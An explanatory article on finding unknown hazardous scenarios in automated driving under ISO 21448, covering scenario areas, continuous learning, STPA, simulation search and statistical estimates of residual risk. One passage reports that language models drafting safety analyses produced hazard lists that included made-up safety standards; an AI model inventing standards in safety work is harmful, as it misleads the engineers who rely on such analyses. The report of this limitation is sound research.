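# Detecting unknown scenarios that trigger hazardous behaviour in continuously learning automotive AI

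## What an unknown hazardous scenario is, and what continuous learning means in a car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. It can drive dangerously even when every sensor and computer works properly, if it meets a situation that its developers did not foresee or did not train it for. An unknown hazardous scenario is one that leads to hazardous behaviour and that the developer has not yet identified. Finding such scenarios is part of a discipline called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance.

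The discipline takes its vocabulary from ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), and ISO (2026) had a working draft of the second edition by July.

Machine learning makes the search harder to finish because developers keep retraining the neural networks in their vehicles, and a new version can fix one dangerous behaviour while introducing another.

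### From a row of cones to a collision

In an invented example, a road crew closes the right-hand lane of a freeway at night with a slanting row of cones. The crew leaves the old lane markings in place, and they shine in the headlights of an automated car approaching at 100 km/h. The car's lane-finding network learned from recordings in which painted lines almost always bounded the lane to drive in, so it outputs a lane that runs straight through the cones. The object detector reports some cones, but with low confidence, and the planning software discards them as clutter. The car enters the closed lane without slowing down.

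ISO (2022) names each link in this chain. The triggering condition is the specific condition of a scenario that initiates the system's reaction, which here is bright old paint leading into cones in the dark. It activates a functional insufficiency, of which there are two kinds. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the network's reliance on paint. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developer asked for; perhaps no requirement stated that cones override markings. An insufficiency in one element of the system produces an output insufficiency, in this case the wrong lane estimate. This contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, either alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements. In the invented car, the hazardous behaviour required two wrong outputs, because a confident cone detector would have stopped the car despite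 the lane estimate.

A hazard causes harm only if it occurs in a scenario where it can hurt someone and nobody gains control in time. A car that enters an empty closed lane flattens some cones, but the same behaviour may kill people if a crew is working there.

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2023) add a link at the front of the chain for neural networks. They trace each functional insufficiency to a source they call a safety concern, such as training data that contained nothing similar. They warn against working backwards from the wrong output alone, because very different triggering conditions can produce the same output and need different remedies. For example, wet asphalt under street lamps might also produce a lane estimate that runs through cones, but more training pictures of old paint would do little to fix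 that.

The failure in the lane closure is a functional insufficiency rather than a component fault. ISO 26262, the standard on functional safety, covers faults such as a corroded connector, a flipped memory bit, or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. The standard is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. In the lane closure, the function does work as intended, or at least as built. If a workshop replaced the camera and the computer, the car would still drive into the same cones the next night, as would every other car with the same software. Self-diagnosis would not help, because no part is broken. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault, but treats it separately because it requires its own measures.

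### The conditions a car is meant to handle, and what it does when it cannot

The car's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, for which the developer has specified the system. It determines whether the car should have been driving itself at the lane closure. An ODD of freeways by day and night up to 110 km/h includes the lane closure unless the developer excludes roadworks. Even then, the car must still recognise roadworks to hand over or stop.

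No ODD can list everything that matters. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a single intersection. A short description can cover its lanes, signs and road users, but a neural network that processes camera images also responds to illumination, colour and texture, and the possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite. The ODD therefore remains a coarse description in human terms, and it includes situations that the people who wrote it never imagined.

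A scenario is narrower than an ODD and has a duration. In ISO's terms, a scene is a snapshot, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes that includes what the road users do. The duration matters for safety. For example, traffic cones are far more dangerous when a truck alongside the car blocks a lane change.

When an ADS cannot continue a trip, it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, to bring the vehicle to a lower-risk state. Regulators are starting to require this. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires a Level 3 system (one that drives itself while a person stays ready to take over) to perform the manoeuvre when that person fails to respond, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. Some risk remains after the manoeuvre, for example if the car has stopped in a live freeway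 lane at night. A more basic limitation is that, by ISO's definition, the fallback follows a failure, a detected insufficiency or detected hazardous behaviour. In the lane closure, nothing has failed and the vehicle has not detected a problem, so the manoeuvre never begins.

### Four areas, and whose ignorance counts

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within an ODD by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering that practitioners use. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, Area 2 known hazardous ones, Area 3 unknown hazardous ones and Area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. SOTIF work aims to evaluate and reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3.

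ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the standard's withdrawn predecessor, describes how developers shrink Area 3 as far as an acceptable level of effort allows. Every hazardous scenario they detect moves to Area 2, and they then move it to Area 1 by improving the function or restricting its use. For the lane closure, that would mean teaching the car to obey cones, or barring it from freeways with roadworks until it can.

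*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows the same movement between areas in a simulator. Its method writes a spatial layout into a machine-readable file, runs it in the Unity-3D engine and checks whether the navigation software violates a safety boundary. If it does, the method flags the layout as Area 3. Safety engineers then treat the layout as Area 2 and develop a mitigation that should bring it into Area 1. The file also serves as a reproducible record of the triggering condition. Layouts without a violation count as Area 1 at once, which is generous because a clean run is evidence only about that layout, in that simulator, with that version of the software.

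The sizes of the areas can also mislead. The 2019 text suggests picturing each area's size as its share of all scenarios, but risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Removing a thousand trivial scenarios from Area 3 may improve safety less than finding the lane closure. The scenarios in Area 3 also can't be counted, because they are by definition unknown. The 2022 edition therefore calls for an argument about residual risk, the risk that remains after the safety measures. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 calls for validation that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 calls for monitoring in the field to check that estimate and identify new risks as the surroundings change.

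Whether a scenario is unknown depends on the developer and the time. ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's lifecycle. Road workers know that old paint can remain visible beside cones, and a rival company may have solved the problem years ago, but for the developer of the invented car the scenario remains in Area 3 until someone there identifies it. A useful entry in a scenario catalogue therefore includes a date and a software version, so that a reviewer can tell whether "known, not hazardous" describes the car now on the road or an earlier version.

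Developers can miss a scenario in several ways, which call for different searches. The scenario may contain a new condition, as electric scooters once were. It may combine familiar conditions in a new way, as in the lane closure. The training data there contained cones, darkness and old markings, but hardly ever all of them together. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent give 190 pairs and more than a million complete combinations, so nobody tests them all. A known condition may also appear in an unexpected form, such as a cone lying on its side and grey with dirt.

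In *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) make a related distinction for perception models. Familiar objects under different conditions are a "domain shift", which developers can often anticipate and partly cover when they collect data. New categories of object are a "semantic shift", which developers cannot fully anticipate. New combinations are hard to classify as either, because every object belongs to a known category and none of the conditions need be unusual on its own.

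### Novel is not the same as hazardous

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs from the data on which a model was trained, and software can measure that difference to some extent. Whether the input leads to a hazard depends on what the vehicle then does, so an out-of-distribution input is not the same as an unknown hazardous scenario.

Abrecht and colleagues give an example in which an unknown input may or may not lead to a hazard. A network encounters a new kind of road sign that requires drivers to stop. If it fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it confuses the sign with a different one that also requires a stop, the car stops and no hazard follows, although the input was just as new and the classification just as wrong. ISO gives an example of a familiar object triggering a hazard, in which an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign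 for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A dry freeway in daylight with fresh markings | An ordinary road sign that the braking system mistakes for a vehicle ahead |
| **Novel input** | A new kind of stop sign that the network confuses with another sign ordering a stop | The same new sign, which the network fails to recognise, so that the car drives on |

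A detector that responds only to novelty raises a false alarm in the lower left cell and fails to raise one for the hazard in the upper right cell. Both errors are serious. Cars on open roads constantly encounter harmless oddities, and a car that stopped for each of them would itself be a hazard.

Being unknown is also different from being novel. A scenario is novel if it is unlike the training data, and unknown if the developer's staff have not identified it. A dangerous situation may occur thousands of times in the training data without anyone noticing that the model handles it badly. A developer may also know that the car cannot cope with snow, and have excluded snow from the ODD, without having trained the model on any images of snow.

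### Three things called continuous learning

The phrase covers three arrangements that differ in where the learning happens and in whether anyone tests the result before it steers a car.

In the most conservative form of continuous learning, the model in the vehicle is frozen. Vehicles record data, and the developer selects and labels some of it, retrains the model on its own computers, tests the new version and sends it to the fleet over the air. Shoeb and colleagues describe this cycle as a "data engine" in which collection, batch retraining, deployment and shadow testing follow one another. In shadow mode, software runs on a vehicle without controlling it, so that engineers can compare its decisions with those actually taken. Between releases the whole fleet runs one deployed checkpoint, the version of the model in service, so a finding confirmed for one car holds for all of them. The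 invented car and every other car in the fleet would go on misreading the closure every night until the next release.

Adaptation on the vehicle itself, often called online learning, changes the model's parameters while the car is in use. A car that passes the same roadworks each evening might learn to follow the cones. It might also learn something wrong from a week of odd traffic. After some months, each car would run a slightly different model, and none would run the one the developer tested before release.

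Federated learning falls in between. Each vehicle computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a server, which combines the changes from all the vehicles into a shared model. The recordings can stay in the cars, which helps with privacy and bandwidth, but engineers then lack the footage they would need to notice the cones. The developer can still test and freeze the combined model before any car drives with it.

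Public evidence suggests that production cars use frozen models. By 2021 the working party on automated vehicles at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) was already separating continuous learning in an individual vehicle from learning across a fleet, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. In the 2022 discussion of FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from the international motoring federation, the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs its own approval before deployment. CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), written jointly with the suppliers' association CLEPA, set out the principle that developers validate software and then freeze it. France's expert welcomed this principle, and the expert from the UN's telecommunication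 agency wanted the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles. WP.29's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) does not include a ban, but it recommends validating AI systems before deployment and renewing certification when an update significantly modifies a certified function.

This evidence consists of rules and stated positions, not a survey of cars on sale. It is most relevant to countries where an authority approves each vehicle type. Manufacturers in Canada and the United States certify their own vehicles, and Canada's expert complained that the industry paper considered only the treaty behind type approval. There is even less evidence on federated learning, and the session reports mention no production driving system that uses it. Even when the network is frozen, new map data can change how an ADS performs.

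The current dispute is about the pace of releases. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities audit how a company manages its AI development, including change control and monitoring in operation, so that the company could update its models without new approval each time.

### The order of the work

With a frozen model and periodic releases, the work on unknown hazardous scenarios repeats in a fixed order. Before release, developers search for hazardous scenarios by analysis, simulation and test driving, and might find the lane closure by combining cones with old paint. They then estimate how much hazard the search has missed. On the road, monitors are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or unsafe behaviour early enough for a minimal risk manoeuvre. Engineers then confirm which recorded events reveal a real triggering condition, for example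 by replaying the approach with and without the old markings. They retrain the model and check for forgetting, the loss of abilities that the earlier version had.

The update then goes through approval under new rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that WP.29 adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. After approval, the developer monitors the updated fleet, where the next unknown scenario may be one that the old model handled without difficulty.

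## Searching for hazardous scenarios before release

Developers can search for unknown hazardous scenarios in two ways before the car goes into service. Analysts study the system's design to identify road conditions that could make it fail. Test engineers run the driving software in a simulator, vary the traffic and surroundings, and record when it fails. Analysis needs no working software, so it can begin while the car is still a concept, but it finds only conditions that somebody thinks of. Simulation can produce unanticipated combinations of conditions, provided the simulator can represent each condition.

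### From the design of the system to the road

ISO 21448 suggests system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) as one method for the analysis. STPA looks for inadequate control as well as component failures, which suits SOTIF. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps, shown here for the lane closure.

1. The analysts define losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death. A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, here "the vehicle enters a part of the road that is closed to traffic". The handbook warns against naming components at this point. A hazard such as "the camera misses a cone" would hide every other route into the closed lane.
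2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of feedback loops. The planner sends a path to a motion controller, which steers and brakes, and the perception software returns a lane estimate and a list of objects. Every controller has a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. At the lane closure, the planner's process model contains an open lane that runs straight ahead.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, because the controller gives it in the wrong situation, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. The invented planner gives no command to change lanes when cones close its lane. A lane change that ends too soon would be just as bad if the car returned to the closed lane before the end of the works.
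4. They write loss scenarios that explain each unsafe control action. The planner gives no command because its process model is wrong, and the process model is wrong because the lane network followed the paint and the planner discarded the cones as clutter.

This explanation concerns the inside of the car, but developers also need to know what on the road triggers the hazardous behaviour. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, therefore added a fifth step, in which analysts name triggering conditions for each loss scenario. They tried the method on a single hazard, in which a Level 4 vehicle, which drives without a person ready to take over, comes too close to pedestrians. They considered two hazardous behaviours: failing to stop for a pedestrian in the lane, and steering out of the lane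 towards one nearby. From these behaviours they derived 12 unsafe control actions and 103 loss scenarios. Only 55 of the scenarios were relevant to SOTIF, since many of the others involved faults in control units or communication networks. The team linked the 55 to 18 triggering conditions, such as a low sun that blinds the sensors. Some conditions applied to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible conditions.

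STPA produces a lot of material from one hazard, and Graubohm and colleagues leave open how well the method scales and how a reviewer could check its thoroughness. They worry most about the list of hazardous behaviours, which analysts have to supply themselves. If the analysts forget one, its control actions and loss scenarios never enter the analysis. Critics have called the procedure haphazard brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that analysts trace causes from a stated hazard through a diagram, so the result depends less on one person's experience. This is a fair defence of how the causes are traced, but people still draw the diagram and write the list of hazardous behaviours. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them.

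Language models can now draft such analyses. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from four vendors analysed several hardware systems, including automatic emergency braking. Each listed between seven and thirteen losses, and they agreed on the core themes, such as deaths in collisions, property damage and legal liability. Agreement at this step is weak evidence of a good analysis, because most engineers would write down the same losses. It is harder to think of a specific trigger, such as old paint shining in headlights, and models trained on similar text may all overlook it. When the researchers applied the tool to itself, the hazards it listed included made-up safety standards and undisclosed differences between runs.

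### Lists of conditions and ways to combine them

A list of triggering conditions means analysts don't have to rely on memory. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) lists triggering events for a highway system that keeps and changes lanes, with separate lists for the camera, the radar, the maps and each algorithm, including the one that models the lane. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) arranges its list as a hierarchy that runs from environmental conditions through weather and snow to heavy snow. It applies the list to a robot vehicle that uses laser scanners to brake for a stationary object on a straight road. The researchers added one condition at a time and judged whether it would disturb the sensors, the perception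 algorithms, the decision or the brakes. Heavy fog, for example, might register as a solid object and cause needless braking.

Heavy rain shows how an ordinary condition can defeat a correct formula. The robot starts to brake at a distance of

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *ρa*)² / 2*b*,

where *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time and *b* the deceleration when braking. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a deceleration of 5 m/s², *d* is about 40 m. If a wet road reduced the deceleration to 3 m/s², the formula would require about 57 m. Software that still assumed 5 m/s² would begin to brake 17 m too late, although every component worked as designed.

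Adding each condition on its own makes causes easy to identify, but it would probably miss the lane closure, because the invented car may cope with darkness, cones and old paint separately. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) describes a convention in which an edge case lies at the boundary of one parameter and a corner case arises from a combination of normal parameters.

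Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to search for corner cases. With twenty conditions that are each present or absent, eight well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of conditions in all four settings (both present, both absent, or either one alone). The lane closure needs three conditions together, so a set that covers only pairs may still miss it. Covering every triple takes dozens of scenarios, still far fewer than the roughly one million needed to test every combination. The smaller set helps only if the list includes the conditions that trigger the hazard.

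An ontology records how the items on a list relate to each other, in a form that software can process. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis by Wan (2025), presents an ontology that connects scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and a tool that uses it to generate triggering conditions. For the invented car, such an ontology might record that the lane network relies on paint, that road crews leave old paint in place and that cones override it. Software could combine these facts into a candidate triggering condition that nobody had written down, but not if the fact about road crews was missing. In November 2025, Wan judged that no mature method yet existed for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

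### Simulation search as an algorithm

Road testing alone is too slow to find rare combinations. Suppose 50 test cars each drive 400 km a night, and a closure with misleading old paint occurs once in a million kilometres. The fleet would encounter one such closure about every 50 nights, each time at only one speed and with one arrangement of cones. A simulator can run hundreds of arrangements in an evening without endangering a road crew, and engineers can repeat the same runs after each retraining.

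A simulation search has these parts:

- The parameter space sets a range for everything that may vary. For the lane closure, it might include the car's speed (80 to 110 km/h), the spacing of the cones, the brightness of the old paint and the position of a truck alongside.
- The criticality measure scores how close a run came to harm. A common choice is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. For a car travelling at 100 km/h, 50 m from a stationary cone, it is 1.8 s.
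- The oracle decides whether the run counts as a failure, for example because a wheel crossed the line of cones.
- The optimiser or sampler uses the scores to choose the next scenarios.
- The stopping rule ends the search, usually when the time budget runs out.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used a typical search loop in *SimFusion*. Their program spreads a first batch of 10 to 20 scenarios across the parameter space, runs them and scores them. It then repeatedly selects parents, favouring the most critical scenarios, mixes their parameters, changes some values slightly and runs the offspring. After a few hours, the search reaches its time limit and the program returns every scenario that the oracle marked as a failure. The stopping point therefore does not indicate how many failures remain, and estimating that number requires separate statistical methods.

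A search can miss a hazard that its criticality measure does not capture. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) notes that earlier search methods typically score scenarios by their closeness to a collision, such as the distance between two vehicles. Driving into an empty closed lane scores as safe on that measure, so the search moves on to other scenarios. Engineers would need a different score to find this hazard, such as how far the car's path crosses the line of cones.

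### Five ways to choose the next scenario

| Method | How it chooses scenarios | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Independently, within the set ranges | Rare failures |
| Combinatorial coverage | So that every pair or triple of listed conditions occurs | Failures that depend on exact timing, and conditions not on the list |
| Optimisation | By altering the most critical scenarios so far | Failures unlike those it has already approached |
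| Adaptive stress testing | Moment by moment, favouring likely disturbances that lead to failure | Failures that its model of disturbances excludes or rates as very unlikely |
| Generative world model | By producing scenes with a network trained on recordings | Things that the recordings lack |

If ordinary traffic produces a failure once in a million runs, random sampling needs about a million runs to find one. Rare-event samplers need fewer because they divide the search into stages. Subset simulation, for example, might use six levels of increasing danger, each reached by one in ten runs from the level below. At a thousand runs per level, the search takes 6,000 runs. To reach the next level, the sampler makes small random changes to the scenarios that reached the current one and keeps the changed scenarios that are still at least that dangerous.

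Adaptive stress testing treats a scenario as a series of decisions. At each step, a method such as tree search or reinforcement learning picks a disturbance, for example how hard a truck in the next lane brakes. The method is rewarded for causing a failure and penalised for using improbable disturbances. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that samplers and tree searches assume that simulations take little compute. People who use these methods also generally choose the parameters themselves instead of deriving them from crash records.

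A generative world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, often as camera images, so it can serve as the simulator. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions with 21 practitioners at a car company about several methods that use parts of this approach. One method, SafeMVDrive, uses a vision-language model to pick the most dangerous nearby vehicle, generates a path for it that leads to a collision or near miss, and turns the result into multi-camera video. Another, CADiffusion, edits road images to disrupt lane detection while preserving the road's geometry. The practitioners found CADiffusion valuable for studying how perception errors affect the planned path, and SafeMVDrive promising but hard to fit into their existing tools.

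CADiffusion comes closest to what the invented developer needs, because it could test many versions of misleading paint. But a generator trained on the same kind of recordings as the car may miss the same scenarios. If the recordings rarely show old lines running under cones, the generator may leave the lines out, and the car will pass without being tested on them.

### An experiment with two kinds of simulator

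SimFusion measured how much the choice of simulator matters. High-fidelity simulators model sensors and vehicle physics in detail, while low-fidelity ones simplify them to save time. The researchers tested Autoware Mini and the motion planner FrenetiX, two driving systems that also run on real research vehicles. The three scenarios were a pedestrian crossing the road, a slower car cutting in, and a lane change on a highway.

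The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both the fast and the detailed simulator. The two gave the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these matching results were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the results would match. During the search, a scenario ran in the fast simulator if the classifier predicted a match with high confidence, and otherwise in the detailed one.

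They compared this with searches in a single simulator and searches using a surrogate, a model that predicts the criticality score so that some simulator runs can be skipped. Each method had the same time budget and six attempts at each scenario. The table shows the average number of failures the detailed simulator confirmed per attempt.

| Search method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
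| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and used 31% fewer detailed runs. Choosing between the two simulators at random captured most of this gain. Using a classifier to make that choice gave SimFusion an advantage over random choice of 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Relying on the fast simulator also carries a safety risk because it misses some failures. When the researchers re-ran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the pedestrian cases and 16% of the lane changes failed in the detailed one.

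These counts are also a poor measure of how many distinct hazards exist. The 247 pedestrian failures differ only in the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. A person wrote the scenario template, so the search could find dangerous values for these variables but not a new kind of situation. For the lane change, the oracle also counted a run as a failure if the car ended more than 2 m from its goal, which is not necessarily dangerous.

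The fast simulator for Autoware Mini could not have produced the invented lane closure failure, because it gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles. A failure that begins with poorly detected cones requires simulated sensors. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* has a similar limit because it describes the surroundings on a grid of symbolic coordinates, which can record a cone's position but not the glare of old paint.

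### Checking that a simulated failure could happen

The usual first check is to repeat the failure in a more accurate simulator, as Sorokin and colleagues did with every failure found in their faster, simpler one. This rules out failures caused by errors in the simpler simulator, but not those caused by errors that both simulators share.

Engineers then need to know whether any driver could have avoided the collision. CCTest, one of the methods that the practitioners assessed, uses vehicle dynamics to calculate the hardest situations that a car can still manage. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 48 m to stop. If the cones in a simulated closure become visible at 30 m, braking at that rate will not stop the car in time. The run may still expose a real insufficiency in how the car chose its speed, since it was driving too fast to stop within the distance it could see.

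Developers can also check whether a scenario is likely on real roads. The OSG method scores this likelihood, or naturalness, with a model trained on recorded traffic, and the practitioners preferred methods that draw on real data. They doubted the value of failures caused by altering individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such an image. They took failures caused by patterned clothing more seriously, because they had seen clothing colours hide pedestrians from perception software in practice. However, filtering by naturalness can remove the unknown scenarios that a developer most needs to find. If the recordings contain no closures with old paint, for example, the lane closure will get a low score and be filtered out.

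The strongest check is to repeat the scenario with a physical car. The invented developer could set up cones over worn paint on a closed track and drive the car towards them at night. If the car enters the closed lane there too, the failure does not depend on the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues did not take this step. In their review of SOTIF research, Patel and colleagues also describe several proposed methods that still need real-world validation.

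Engineers can reproduce a failure without knowing what caused it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* treats a whole layout as the triggering condition, but they need to know which part of it triggered the behaviour. To find out, they have to remove the cones, the darkness and the old paint one at a time, as they would with an event from fleet data.

### What a 2023 review found missing, and what has come since

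Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers and concluded that no existing technique met the standard's requirements. Optimisation found hazardous scenarios but did not explore widely, combinatorial methods explored widely without aiming for hazards, and methods based on recordings were realistic but depended on what the recordings contained. Most work varied the behaviour of other road users, while temporary changes such as construction sites and road closures received the least attention on average. No automated method included everything a real road might contain. Missing items included gravel, snow, motorbikes and yellow lane markings. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommended combining techniques, developing methods that scale to large ODDs, and finding a way to measure the quality of a set of scenarios regardless of how it was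 made.

Later work has made the most progress in combining techniques. OSG, for example, combines a search for risk with a model of natural traffic and a mechanism that keeps the scenarios varied. Progress on scale is more mixed. *Drivora* (2026) provides shared software that runs simulations in parallel and connects to 12 driving systems, but its developers have not yet used it to compare testing methods broadly. The practitioners who spoke to Song and colleagues said their infrastructure could not yet support large-scale, arbitrary changes to scenarios, because many of their scenarios were recordings that they could not fully modify.

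Methods for generating critical scenarios still seem to neglect roadworks. Of the 16 methods in Song and colleagues' review, eight change the behaviour of surrounding traffic and only one, CADiffusion, focuses on lane markings. A developer who relies on published methods would have to build lane-closure scenarios by hand.

Researchers still have no accepted measure of whether a set of scenarios is good enough. *Dynasto* (2026) argues that tests should uncover failures that are diverse and plausible as well as numerous, and researchers can measure diversity by grouping similar failures. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion reached 94% of the groups that the compared methods found between them, but its failures were spread less evenly than those of the other methods. This percentage only compares the searches with one another, and it leaves out any group that they all missed. Song and colleagues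 found only one relevant study on the completeness of testing for end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. The practitioners still did not know what coverage to aim for, or how coverage relates to safety.

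## Estimating how much hazard remains undiscovered

After the search before release, the developer still has to show that the risk from scenarios the search missed is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that ISO 21448 requires statistical testing for this. The simplest such evidence is a long distance driven without a hazardous event.

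### How much a clean test drive proves

If hazardous events happen independently and at a constant average rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. A developer whose cars cover *n* kilometres without an event can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), because a higher rate would have produced at least one event in more than 95% of such tests.

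The same formula gives the chance that a test fleet encounters a particular condition. If a lane closure with misleading old paint occurs once per million kilometres, a fleet that drives 3 million kilometres has about a 95% chance of encountering at least one. The invented developer's 50 test cars, each driving 400 km a night, would take 150 nights to cover that distance. After five nights they would have driven 100,000 km, with a less than 10% chance of encountering one.

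*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes how an annex to ISO 21448 uses the formula to calculate a required test distance. The example is an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. The developer first sets a maximum acceptable rate *A* of such events, for instance from statistics on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The cars must drive −ln(*α*)/*A* kilometres without an event, where *α* is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. If *A* is one event per 10 million kilometres and *α* is 5%, the distance is about 30 million kilometres.

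If the car brakes for no reason before it has covered that distance, it fails the test, and the developer may not extend the test. Betschinske and colleagues' procedure calls for modifying the system and running a new test. Repeating the test with an unchanged car would make the result meaningless, because a car exactly at the acceptable limit has a 5% chance of passing one test but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

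The result also depends on the routes. Driving thirty million kilometres on dry motorways in daylight would not test how the car handles roadworks at night. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that some failures are neither random nor independent, so brute-force testing is likely to miss them. For example, the invented car fails at the lane closure every night, but a test fleet that uses other roads would never encounter that failure.

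Developers can shorten the test by estimating separately how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the car then behaves hazardously. Suppose recordings from older cars show, with 97.5% confidence, that closures with misleading paint occur at most once per million kilometres. About 370 test-track runs in which the car never enters the closed lane would show, with the same confidence, that it does so in at most 1% of runs. Together, these results show with at least 95% confidence that the hazard occurs at most once per 100 million kilometres, provided the track runs resemble real closures. Showing the same by driving alone would take 300 million kilometres. But the method works only for a triggering condition that somebody has already identified. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing test distance and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

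### Counting the types seen only once

The distance driven without a hazardous event doesn't account for the other events the cars encountered. Test fleets record thousands of unusual events, and the rare types among them help estimate how many types are still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the probability that the next event is of a new type at about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of events so far and *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If 120 of 10,000 recorded events are of types seen exactly once, the next event has about a 1.2% chance of being of a new type.

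One can understand the estimate by removing each event from the records in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the other 9,999. For 120 events it does not, so each of them would have been the first of its type if it had come last. This gives a 1.2% chance that the next event is of a new type. If the fleet records one event every 500 km, a new type should appear about every 42,000 km.

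The estimate assumes that the events are independent samples of the driving the car will do in service. Fleet recordings rarely meet this condition. Ten cars caught in the same snowstorm may record the same type of event ten times, which makes that type look common. Recordings made in summer give little information about winter driving. Cars also save only events that match a recording trigger (a rule for saving or uploading a stretch of driving data), so a type that matches no trigger is never counted.

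The definition of a type matters just as much. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrated this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from body-worn motion sensors. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 types by activity, 44 when they also distinguished the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they added the intensity of movement. The estimated share of situations with too little data rose each time, although the recordings were the same. In driving, if "roadworks" is a single type, the lane closure counts as already seen. If the definition includes the lighting, the layout of the cones, the state of the paint and the position of nearby trucks, almost every event is unique and the estimate approaches 100%.

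A figure such as 1.2% therefore means little without the list of types behind it. A developer can make it more credible by fixing the definitions of the types before counting, and by also reporting the result for coarser and finer definitions. Even then, the figure is only the probability of encountering a new type, which may be harmless. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by its consequences, but nobody can assign a weight to an unseen type.

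### Koopman's heavy tail

Suppose 10,000 triggering conditions remain undiscovered, and a car meets each of them once per 100 million km on average. The car then meets one of the conditions about every 10,000 km, and fixing a single condition prevents only 0.01% of these encounters. A test of a million km would include about 100 encounters, nearly all with different conditions. Fixing every condition found in the test would increase the average distance between encounters from 10,000 km to only about 10,100 km.

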